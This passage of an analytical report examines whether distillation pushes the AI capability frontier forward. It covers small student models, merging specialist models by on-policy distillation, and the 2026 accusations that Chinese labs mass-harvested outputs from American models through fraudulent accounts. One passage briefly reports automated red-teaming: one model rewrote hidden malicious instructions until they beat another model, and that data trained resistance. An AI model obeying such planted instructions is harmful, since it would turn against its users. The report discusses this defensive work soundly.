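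| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.9 | 19.0 | 10.9 | 17.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 80.1 | 80.9 | 71.5 | 74.2 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the smaller model with tools does better than the larger one without them. On GPQA Diamond, tools add less than 3 points to the smaller model's score, which remains 6 points below the larger model's score without tools. GPQA questions are meant to be "Google-proof", with answers that are hard to find by searching. It isn't clear how much of the gain on either benchmark came from the browser, since some questions only need a calculation.

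Looking facts up is difficult partly because a model has to know what to search for. Suppose a model is asked why the level of a cholesterol drug in a patient's blood rose after a change of diet. It would help to search for grapefruit, which blocks an enzyme that breaks down some of these drugs, but the question mentions neither the fruit nor the enzyme. A model without this background has to find the right subject before it can check the details. Science questions often depend on dozens of such unstated facts.

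A model also has to detect when it lacks a fact. GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer only about 2% of SimpleQA questions, although it got more than nine out of ten wrong. A model that rarely declines may not search when it should. Developers can train or instruct it to search every time, but then it has to read pages of text for each question, which offsets part of the saving from its small size.

Even when given the right text, a small model may not stick to it. Chaganti (2026), in *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student to summarise news articles. Distillation closed 58% of the gap to its 8-billion-parameter teacher in overall summary quality, but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the article. The student tended to invent details when the article was short. This is weak evidence because only 22 of the test articles were short, but inventing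 details is the problem that search is supposed to fix.

### What "matching the frontier" can mean

A small student does best when the prompt contains the facts it needs. An AIME question states everything except some standard mathematics, and a programming contest gives the full rules of each problem. Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus also scored 30 to 60 points higher than Phi-4 at scheduling meetings, finding short routes between cities and solving logic puzzles, although Microsoft hadn't targeted those tasks in training. Those prompts also contain all the information needed; a meeting problem, for example, lists when everyone is free.

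On tasks like these, a student can match or beat much larger models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 70.4% for R1, which has nearly fifty times as many parameters. R1 scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, 73.0% to 69.3%. The best model in Microsoft's comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 86.7% on AIME and 84% on GPQA Diamond. It beat Phi-4-reasoning-plus by about 9 points in mathematics and 15 in science, so the capability frontier didn't move.

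Anyone who claims that a small model matches the frontier therefore needs to name the task. A 14-billion-parameter student may be able to replace a much larger model for checking a proof or fixing a short program, at a fraction of the cost. The same student could be years behind at answering a doctor's or a lawyer's questions from memory, and more reasoning data would do little to close that gap. Someone who gives the student a search tool has to compare the whole system, including the cost of processing the pages it reads, with a large model that may also be able to search.

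## Distillation in the training of frontier models

None of the small models described so far outperformed the best model available when it was released. By 2026, however, developers of large open-weight models were also using distillation to build those large models. According to Hugging Face, most frontier developers converged on this use that year. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, because they are copies of one model, each with extra training in a single field such as programming. If distillation extends the capability frontier at all, it most likely does so through this use.

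### Why developers train specialists

A developer wants one model that is good at mathematics, programming, web search, following instructions and many other tasks. Reinforcement learning can improve each of these skills, but the training differs greatly between them. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem instantly, whereas a software task may take hundreds of commands before any test runs.

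*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with using RL to train one model in every field. Joint RL mixes prompts from all fields in a single run, and progress in one field can undo progress in another. Sequential RL trains one field at a time, and skills from the early stages fade during the later ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest model of that generation, adds that when a run covers many fields, each batch contains only a few examples from each, so the model learns slowly in all of them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also reports that joint RL was hard to balance.

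Joint RL doesn't always fail. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, reports stable gains in all four domains of a joint run on reasoning problems. Joint RL may work less well when the domains have less in common.

### From specialists to one model

The method in *MOPD* (short for multi-teacher on-policy distillation) has three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on examples from every field. Separate copies of that model then go through RL, one for each field, with rewards suited to that field. Different teams can do this in parallel, and a failed run in programming does not affect the mathematics team. In the third stage, these copies are the teachers for distillation, and the student starts as another copy of the fine-tuned model that has not gone through RL.

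In the last stage, the student writes one attempt at each of a batch of prompts from all fields. The system sends each attempt to the specialist for that prompt's field, which reads it once and returns the probability it would have given to each token. As with a single teacher, training then makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave a lower one. GRPO needs a group of attempts at the same question to compute an advantage, but here one attempt is enough. Ma and colleagues also limit how much any one token can count, so that a very unlikely token can't dominate an update.

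*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline much like that of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, except that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models "entirely replaced" the joint RL stage. Some of the specialists differ in how long they reason rather than in their field, so the student also learns to work at three levels of effort.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because it found that scoring only the token the student wrote made training noisy. NVIDIA tried similar comparisons and got worse results on some tasks, so it is unclear which method is better.

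*GLM-5* uses distillation to recover abilities that later training weakened. The model goes through several RL stages in sequence, followed by a short final stage that uses the versions saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. NVIDIA starts with joint RL, then trains more than ten specialists and distils them into the jointly trained model. It does this twice, and some of the second-round specialists start from the student that the first round improved.

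Other adopters include the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is listed in *MOPD-Router* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from twelve specialist models.

### Comparing the combined model with its specialists

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active. They used three fields: mathematics, following instructions and software repair. To compare the fields fairly, they measured how much of the specialist's improvement each method reproduced:

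normalised score = (method's score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score)

A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means the method matches the specialists. The table leaves out one of the two instruction tests, but the normalised score includes it.

| Model or method | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | Instructions, IFBench (%) | Software, SWE-bench Verified (%) | Normalised score |
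|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist for each field | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 |
| Joint RL | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.882 |
| Adding up parameter changes | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.857 |
| SFT on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.824 |
| Sequential RL | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.775 |
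| Averaging parameters | 47.8 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 0.328 |

The distilled model reproduces about 94% of the specialists' gains, but on average it doesn't beat them. It scores highest of the six methods, though its lead over joint RL is less secure than the last column suggests. The two are nearly tied in mathematics, averaging 58.4% and 58.2%. More than half of the lead comes from software repair, where the distilled model solved eight more of the 500 problems. Each model attempted every problem only once, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

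Distillation needed far fewer attempts than joint RL. It matched the specialist in software repair after about 30,000 attempts, whereas joint RL used 150,000 to 180,000 in each field. But the specialists had already used about as many attempts as joint RL during their own RL, so the whole pipeline takes slightly more training than joint RL. Its practical advantage is that teams can work separately and restart one field without restarting them all.

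Other results weaken the case for this particular method. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned distillation on text the student had not written did just as well, and merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that scores on some tests peak within a few steps of distillation and then decline, so the developer has to choose a stopping point that suits some skills better than others.

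The next table shows results for two much larger models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which introduced the name MOPD, describes Xiaomi's model with 309 billion parameters. That report's comparison omits IFBench, so the IFBench results come from Ma and colleagues. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and GDPval consists of professional tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet or a report. The last column gives the share of the specialist's lead that the student gained.

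| Model | Test | Before (%) | Specialist (%) | After (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173 |
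| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GDPval | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | IMO-AnswerBench | 84.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 | 51 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17 |

On most of these tests, the combined model comes close to its specialist but does not pass it. MiMo-V2-Flash's leads in mathematics are about half a question or less. They may not come from distillation, because by default Xiaomi adds an ordinary RL reward for correct results to the specialist's scores. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that, in a later Xiaomi model, the same addition keeps the student from being limited by any one teacher.

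The Terminal-Bench result is the most interesting for the capability frontier. NVIDIA found that the combined model did much better than the terminal specialist on data science tasks, and suggests that the combined model may have learned useful skills from the office-work specialist. If so, combining the two specialists produced an ability that neither had alone. Testing this would take another run without the office-work specialist.

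A second round of distillation can improve the student further. Ma and colleagues trained new specialists in mathematics and instruction following from their combined model, then distilled those too. The new specialists reached a normalised score of 1.030, slightly above the originals, and the student's score rose from 0.937 to 0.986. The new specialists improved through RL, but they started from a model that distillation had produced.

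### Skills that transfer poorly

The weak results involve specialists trained by SFT instead of RL. MiMo-V2-Flash closed only 32% of the gap on BrowseComp, where the specialist was the only one in Xiaomi's comparison trained by SFT. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter student, which recovered the skill of a finance specialist trained by RL but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical specialists trained by SFT.

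NVIDIA's explanation is the usual limit of on-policy distillation, which is that a teacher can only score what the student writes. RL mostly changes how often a model takes steps it already takes sometimes, so the student's attempts include many of those steps for the specialist to reward. SFT on new text can teach a specialist steps that the student almost never takes, so the specialist has few chances to reward them. For example, NVIDIA's reasoning specialist had trained on 40 billion tokens, most of them written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and scored 32.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. The student had not seen that text and gained only 1.1 points from distillation.

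A short round of supervised fine-tuning on the specialist's training data before distillation helped in some fields. It raised the student's final score from 35.3% to 46.7% on GDPval and from 33.0% to 44.4% on BrowseComp, but by only 0.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the apparent gain from on-policy distillation therefore depends on this fine-tuning.

These limits also make it hard to transfer ability from a stronger model in this way. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and better model from outside the pipeline. The student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 54.5% to 51.6%. With a different version of the loss, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%. At the start, the outside teacher's probabilities differed from the student's about five times as much as the specialist's did, and much of its feedback penalized steps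 that it would not have taken itself.

### Feedback on every token

Developers justify on-policy distillation mainly by its efficiency. The best-known figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT on a teacher's text.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not given |
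| SFT, then RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

*Qwen3 Technical Report* describes using much larger models as teachers for its small ones, which is the familiar compression of a large model into a small one, not a merging of specialist models. Distillation produced a better model than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the computation, but the 1,800 GPU hours it used don't include training the teacher.

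In October 2025, Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, the model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised that to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier part of the SFT curve, Thinking Machines estimate that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken about 2 million prompts, and that Alibaba's RL run used about as much compute as that longer SFT would have. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had built from the same base model, so the run reproduced an ability that Alibaba's training had already produced.

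Distillation is more efficient because the student learns more from each attempt. RLVR gives a 10,000-token attempt a single reward, while a teacher scores every token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the amount of information a student can learn from each attempt grows with the attempt's length under distillation but stays fixed under RL.

Thinking Machines give the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the question looks like arithmetic, and the student treated it that way. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the words that began the wrong line of thought, and almost none to the final answer, which followed from what came before.

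The teacher's scores only measure how closely the student's output matches what the teacher would write, though. nrehiew points out in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that some of the tokens on which a model and its teacher differ most may be matters of style. A program that checks the final answer gives much less information, but it shows whether the answer is right. RL can therefore reward a solution that no existing model would have scored highly, while distillation alone pulls the student toward what a teacher already does.

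### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can also be the same model as the student, but in a better position to answer. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, used this method to train Composer 2.5, a model built from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. The model gets an error message, continues, and may still finish the task, so the final reward barely reflects the mistake.

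Cursor goes back to that point and inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools. The hint shifts probability from the wrong tool to a valid one. Cursor then trains the model without the hint toward those probabilities, for that turn only, while ordinary RL continues on the whole task. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had the hint even when it doesn't.

Composer 2.5 also had 25 times as many synthetic training tasks as its predecessor, so its scores don't show how much the hints contributed. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes it as rivalling OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price, which is progress on the cost frontier.

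Long reasoning can play the same role as a hint. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reason more briefly by distilling from a version of the model that already did, with no reward for correct answers, and the student kept its performance. This reduces the compute needed for each question but does not enable the model to solve harder ones.

In principle the gains could build up. A model that learns to do in a few steps what used to take many could use the time it saves to go further, and then learn from those longer attempts. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way in 2017 by training its network to predict the moves that a long search had chosen. But the rules of Go determined who won each game, which kept the program from reinforcing its own mistakes. A language model would need a comparable check, and RLVR provides one only where a program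 can verify the answer.

Thinking Machines use self-distillation for a more modest purpose, to restore a model's ability to follow instructions after training on a company's internal documents has weakened it. The teacher is the model from before that training, and the student keeps its new knowledge. *GLM-5* does much the same in its final training stage, after all the RL.

### Each generation writes data for the next

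Developers also fine-tune new models on text written by finished ones. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that Xiaomi's own specialised models wrote the responses for the millions of examples in MiMo-V2-Flash's supervised fine-tuning data. For Qwen3, Alibaba generated candidate solutions with its earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and human annotators assessed the responses where that model consistently failed.

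NVIDIA relied more on other developers' open-weight models. GPT-OSS-120B generated about 3.5 million programming traces for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 generated about 3.7 million solutions to mathematics problems.

As with filtered reasoning traces, selection can make such data better than the older model's average output. To teach Nemotron 3 Ultra to write fast code for graphics processors, NVIDIA had models produce several programs for each task, discarded those that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest. If a student trained on these programs produces even better ones in its best attempts, the next generation can start from those.

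The improvement in this cycle comes from the tests that pick out the best attempts. Without them, the older model's mistakes would enter the training data along with its successes. The same tests could serve as the reward for RL, so it is hard to credit the improvement to distillation alone.

### What the largest American developers disclose

Most of this evidence comes from companies that release their models' parameters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic say much less about their best models.

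Google and Meta have both distilled large models into smaller ones. Google's report on Gemma 3, a family of small open-weight models, says that post-training relies on "knowledge distillation from a large IT teacher", where IT stands for instruction-tuned. Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4 used a similar method. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions distillation for the smaller models in that family. Meta said in April 2025 that it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training.

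According to Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 that it had used synthetic data in pre-training. Beren strongly suspects that Western developers generally train on text from their own earlier models, but stresses that this is not based on inside information. Anthropic's system cards list internally generated data among the training sources, but do not specify how much of it a model wrote.

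These statements don't show whether the best closed models go through a stage like MOPD. The open-weight models that do are not the best in every field. Nathan Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that American developers are far ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. The published evidence therefore covers models near the capability frontier, and applying it to the best models takes some guesswork.

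### Whether RL or distillation deserves the credit

Beren argues that "the real capabilities leaps come from the RLVR phases" and that distilled text mostly gives a model a good starting point for them. Lambert makes a similar argument about SFT on other models' text, which he says has become less important to final performance as developers have put more into RL. He adds that multi-teacher distillation makes distillation's contribution harder to trace.

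The comparisons with specialists largely support this view. In each field, RL or new SFT data first produced a better specialist, and distillation then gave the student most of the improvement. On nearly every test, the student either scored no higher than the best existing specialist or beat it by less than two points. This report defines the capability frontier as the best score of any existing model on a test, so combining the specialists usually does not advance it.

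The opposite view is that a collection of specialists is not the same as one capable model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* calls each of its twelve specialists "neither balanced nor deployable alone". A model that can only do mathematics can't run a research project that also needs web search, programming and a written report. DeepSeek replaced a working joint RL stage with distillation, which suggests that its engineers found distillation better at producing one model with every skill.

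How much distillation helps depends on how well a single model could do without it. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, joint RL reached 0.882, so a single model could have learned most of the skills without distillation, at least with three fields. Distillation's advantage may be larger with ten or more. After joint RL, NVIDIA's model scored 28.9% on GDPval and 31.0% on BrowseComp, and the later stages raised those scores to 46.7% and 44.4%. That comparison isn't entirely fair to joint RL, because the specialists had also trained on new data.

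A company could also keep all the specialists and send each request to the right one. For Solar Open 2, that would mean storing twelve models of 250 billion parameters each, or 3 trillion parameters in total. Compared with such a system, the combined model mostly saves memory, which is an advance on the cost frontier rather than the capability frontier.

The exception is a task that needs several skills at once, where one model with all of them may do better than specialists passing the work between them. Results on Terminal-Bench are weak evidence of such an advantage. Tests built from long, mixed tasks would measure it better than separate exams in mathematics, programming and search, since a different specialist can do well on each exam.

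### Cheaper models and more attempts

Distillation could also extend the capability frontier indirectly, by making it cheaper to find new abilities. RL depends on a model occasionally succeeding. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, sixteen attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a success. A distilled model that costs a tenth as much to run can make 160 attempts for the same money, which raises the chance to about 15% if it succeeds as often per attempt. A larger model can then train on any successful solution.

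Cheaper models already do much of the work in building larger ones. In building Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used GPT-OSS-120B to judge whether solutions were correct. It also used a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Super, to rewrite malicious instructions hidden in documents until they succeeded against another, Nemotron 3 Nano, and trained Ultra to ignore such attacks. Using the largest available model for these jobs would have cost more and left less computation for training.

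Faster generation also helps RL, because writing attempts usually takes longer than updating the model. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a small extra component that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check all at once, which made generating RL attempts 1.46 times as fast. NVIDIA later trained this component to match the main model's probabilities more closely, which is distillation within a single model, and gained another 3% to 6% in speed. Most of the speed-up came without this distillation, which happened too late to help with Nemotron 3 Ultra's own RL.

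It is much harder to show that savings like these have led to a new ability. Developers might spend the money on more experiments or on serving more customers, and better chips and software also lower costs. A direct test would compare two research programmes with equal budgets, one with access to distilled models and one without.

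## Distillation from rival labs' models and the gap to the frontier

In 2026, American AI companies and US officials accused Chinese developers of collecting outputs from Claude, GPT and other American models on a large scale and training their own models on them. The dispute is mainly about security and trade, but it also matters for the question of whether distillation advances the capability frontier. The accused companies also train large models of their own, so they are the labs most likely to overtake a rival by distilling from its models, if that is possible.

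### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

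| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts "with high confidence" through network addresses and request metadata, but it didn't publish the underlying records. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some Chinese models also introduce themselves as Claude, which is evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's text.

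The White House made a similar accusation against China in an April memo, as the security association ASIS reported. By July, Trump administration officials had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

In September, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, to the three companies Anthropic had named. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of its details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating.

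China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

OpenAI published two more reports that autumn. The first, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September), concerns protected reasoning, the traces that OpenAI hides from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no evidence for the link. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and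 reports no reply.

The second, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, followed on 20 November. OpenAI said it had detected several campaigns that year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), which names no company behind the campaigns.

### What such volumes could teach

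DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train R1's students. Lambert calls the number very small, perhaps enough to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, by contrast, may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, more than twenty times the total in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. It agrees with Lambert that this much data could meaningfully improve a model after pre-training.

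Smaller volumes can matter too. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted over two days are nearly as many as the 17,000 R1 traces used to more than triple a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score. But that gain was in one subject, and the model already had much of the ability. A lab that wants to match the best models at programming, research and long office tasks needs good examples of each.

Distillation also needs good prompts. Developers typically use about a million for SFT, according to Lambert, and writing them is now often harder than getting the answers. Anthropic says some of the accused labs also used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for their own reinforcement learning. If so, the American models supplied some of the problems as well as the solutions, and counting only reasoning traces would understate what the labs gained.

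### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI and other developers often show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. If a student model learns much more from full traces than from summaries, hiding the traces should slow imitators down.

OpenAI tested this by training student models on one or the other. After SFT, those given exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Webindia123 reports that after further reinforcement learning, they kept their lead when they could use more computation per task. That wording suggests that the lead shrank or disappeared with less computation. The coverage gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in protecting its traces.

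*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on approximate traces had improved as much as those trained on full ones. The two results may be compatible. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), OpenAI's reinforcement learning was "lightweight", and a longer run might have removed the rest of the advantage.

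How much a trace helps also depends on the student and the task. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small general-purpose model, on traces from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The student scored about 57% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with its teacher's 87%. On the harder problems in MATH, it scored only 15%, compared with 62%. Small general-purpose models often struggle with long traces, and this experiment limited training examples to 2,048 tokens, which many traces on hard problems exceed. The companies in the dispute train models hundreds of times larger, so the MATH result probably understates what those models could learn.

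Allouah and colleagues also trained student models on the summaries that commercial models show their users, and the students still learned some of the ability. Hiding traces therefore makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

None of these experiments compares a rival's traces with those a lab could produce using its own models, which is the comparison that matters most to the dispute. Alibaba already used its own QwQ-32B to generate solutions for training Qwen3. If a lab's own traces are nearly as good, a rival's traces mainly save it time.

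### How far copying can take a follower

Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI) combined. A lab with so much less compute can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Ho argues that only inventing better methods gives it a chance of overtaking the leader, while the other two mainly help it catch up.

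Distillation narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one. If distillation makes the follower's compute go four times as far, the follower performs like a lab with four units and is still behind by a factor of 2.5. If the leader also doubles the value of its compute by distilling its own models, the follower is behind by a factor of five.

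Ho guesses that distillation can make a tenfold gap several times smaller but not close it. The efficiency gains of models distilled from R1 varied too much between tests to support an estimate, so he looked for broader cases. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method. Human raters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. Ho calls this evidence "shoddy", and the two cases measure different savings, in training data for Olmo 3 and in parameters for GPT-5-mini. He also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying other models has not removed their need to do research.

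Lambert puts the value of distillation lower, and thinks it is falling. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Chinese labs distil from American models during reinforcement learning. Lambert replied that the strongest models are too expensive to use that way and would add little as graders. A rival's traces are more useful early on, to give a model its first examples in a field where its developer is weak, such as research-level physics. The lab must then generate and filter more data of its own and do a great deal of reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and the best may well be an open-weight model that anyone can use.

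Beren goes further and treats rivals' traces as replaceable. They are a cheap way to start reinforcement learning, but a lab can instead let its model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successes and repeat. It can also pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American labs already spend billions of dollars on this through companies such as Scale and Surge, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Beren's company, Zyphra, also distils from other models, so he has first-hand experience and a stake in the argument.

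OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials describe a far larger transfer. Anthropic says the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The three agencies say distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. OpenAI adds that a copied model can have the original's skill in cybersecurity or biology without its safeguards. These companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation as one of three ways for China to catch up, alongside industrial espionage and getting more computing power.

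Beren and the officials are mostly addressing different questions. Beren argues that Chinese labs could progress without American outputs, while the officials argue that those outputs save the labs time and money. Both can be true, since human experts are slower and more expensive than a model. None of them argues that copying alone would take a lab past its teacher. A lab might still copy to reach the leader's level cheaply and then use reinforcement learning to pass it, as Nemotron-Cascade passed its teacher in contest programming. At the frontier, though, the leader is also doing reinforcement learning, with more compute.

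### The measured lag of open-weight models

Most of the accused companies release open-weight models, so the lag of those models gives a rough measure of how close the followers get. If a model comes out on date t,

lag = t − the first date on which a closed model had reached the same score

A negative or undefined lag would mean that the model had advanced the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated the lag from one index that combines many benchmarks.

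| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. It scored 337 on the index, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. None of these models overtook the closed ones on the index. The true lag is probably longer, because developers may reach a score privately before they release a model.

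The dates also help assess one of the agencies' claims, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's figures, Fable 5 became public around 9 June 2026, and K3 was out by August. Lambert thinks that was too little time for Fable 5 to have mattered as a teacher. A closed model had reached K3's release score 95 days before K3 came out, which was also before Fable 5's release. So even if Moonshot used Fable 5's outputs, they did not bring K3 up to Fable 5's level.

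Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an average of four months from Epoch AI's index. It also notes that the gap resets with each round of releases, so its size depends on when it is measured.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag behind closed ones would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index. Convergence remains possible, since Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared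 with every 5.5 months for closed models.

In cybersecurity, the lag is two or three months longer than Epoch AI's overall average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports for Epoch AI that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field, matches the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Part of the reason may be that American companies guard this ability more closely, which would leave less to copy. But labs may also differ in how much effort they put into cybersecurity, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the lag alone.

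### Why a steady lag fits both accounts

A lab that depended completely on copying a leading lab's models would have to wait for each release, then collect outputs, train on them, test the result and publish. If those steps took four months, the lab would stay about four months behind. When the leader sped up, the follower would too, because it would have better outputs to copy.

Now suppose that the follower copies nothing. Both labs improve their methods and add computing power at the same rate, but the follower has less to start with. Let k be the factor by which it trails in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and let g be the factor by which each lab's effective compute grows in a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when its own effective compute has grown by k:

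lag in months = 12 · log k / log g

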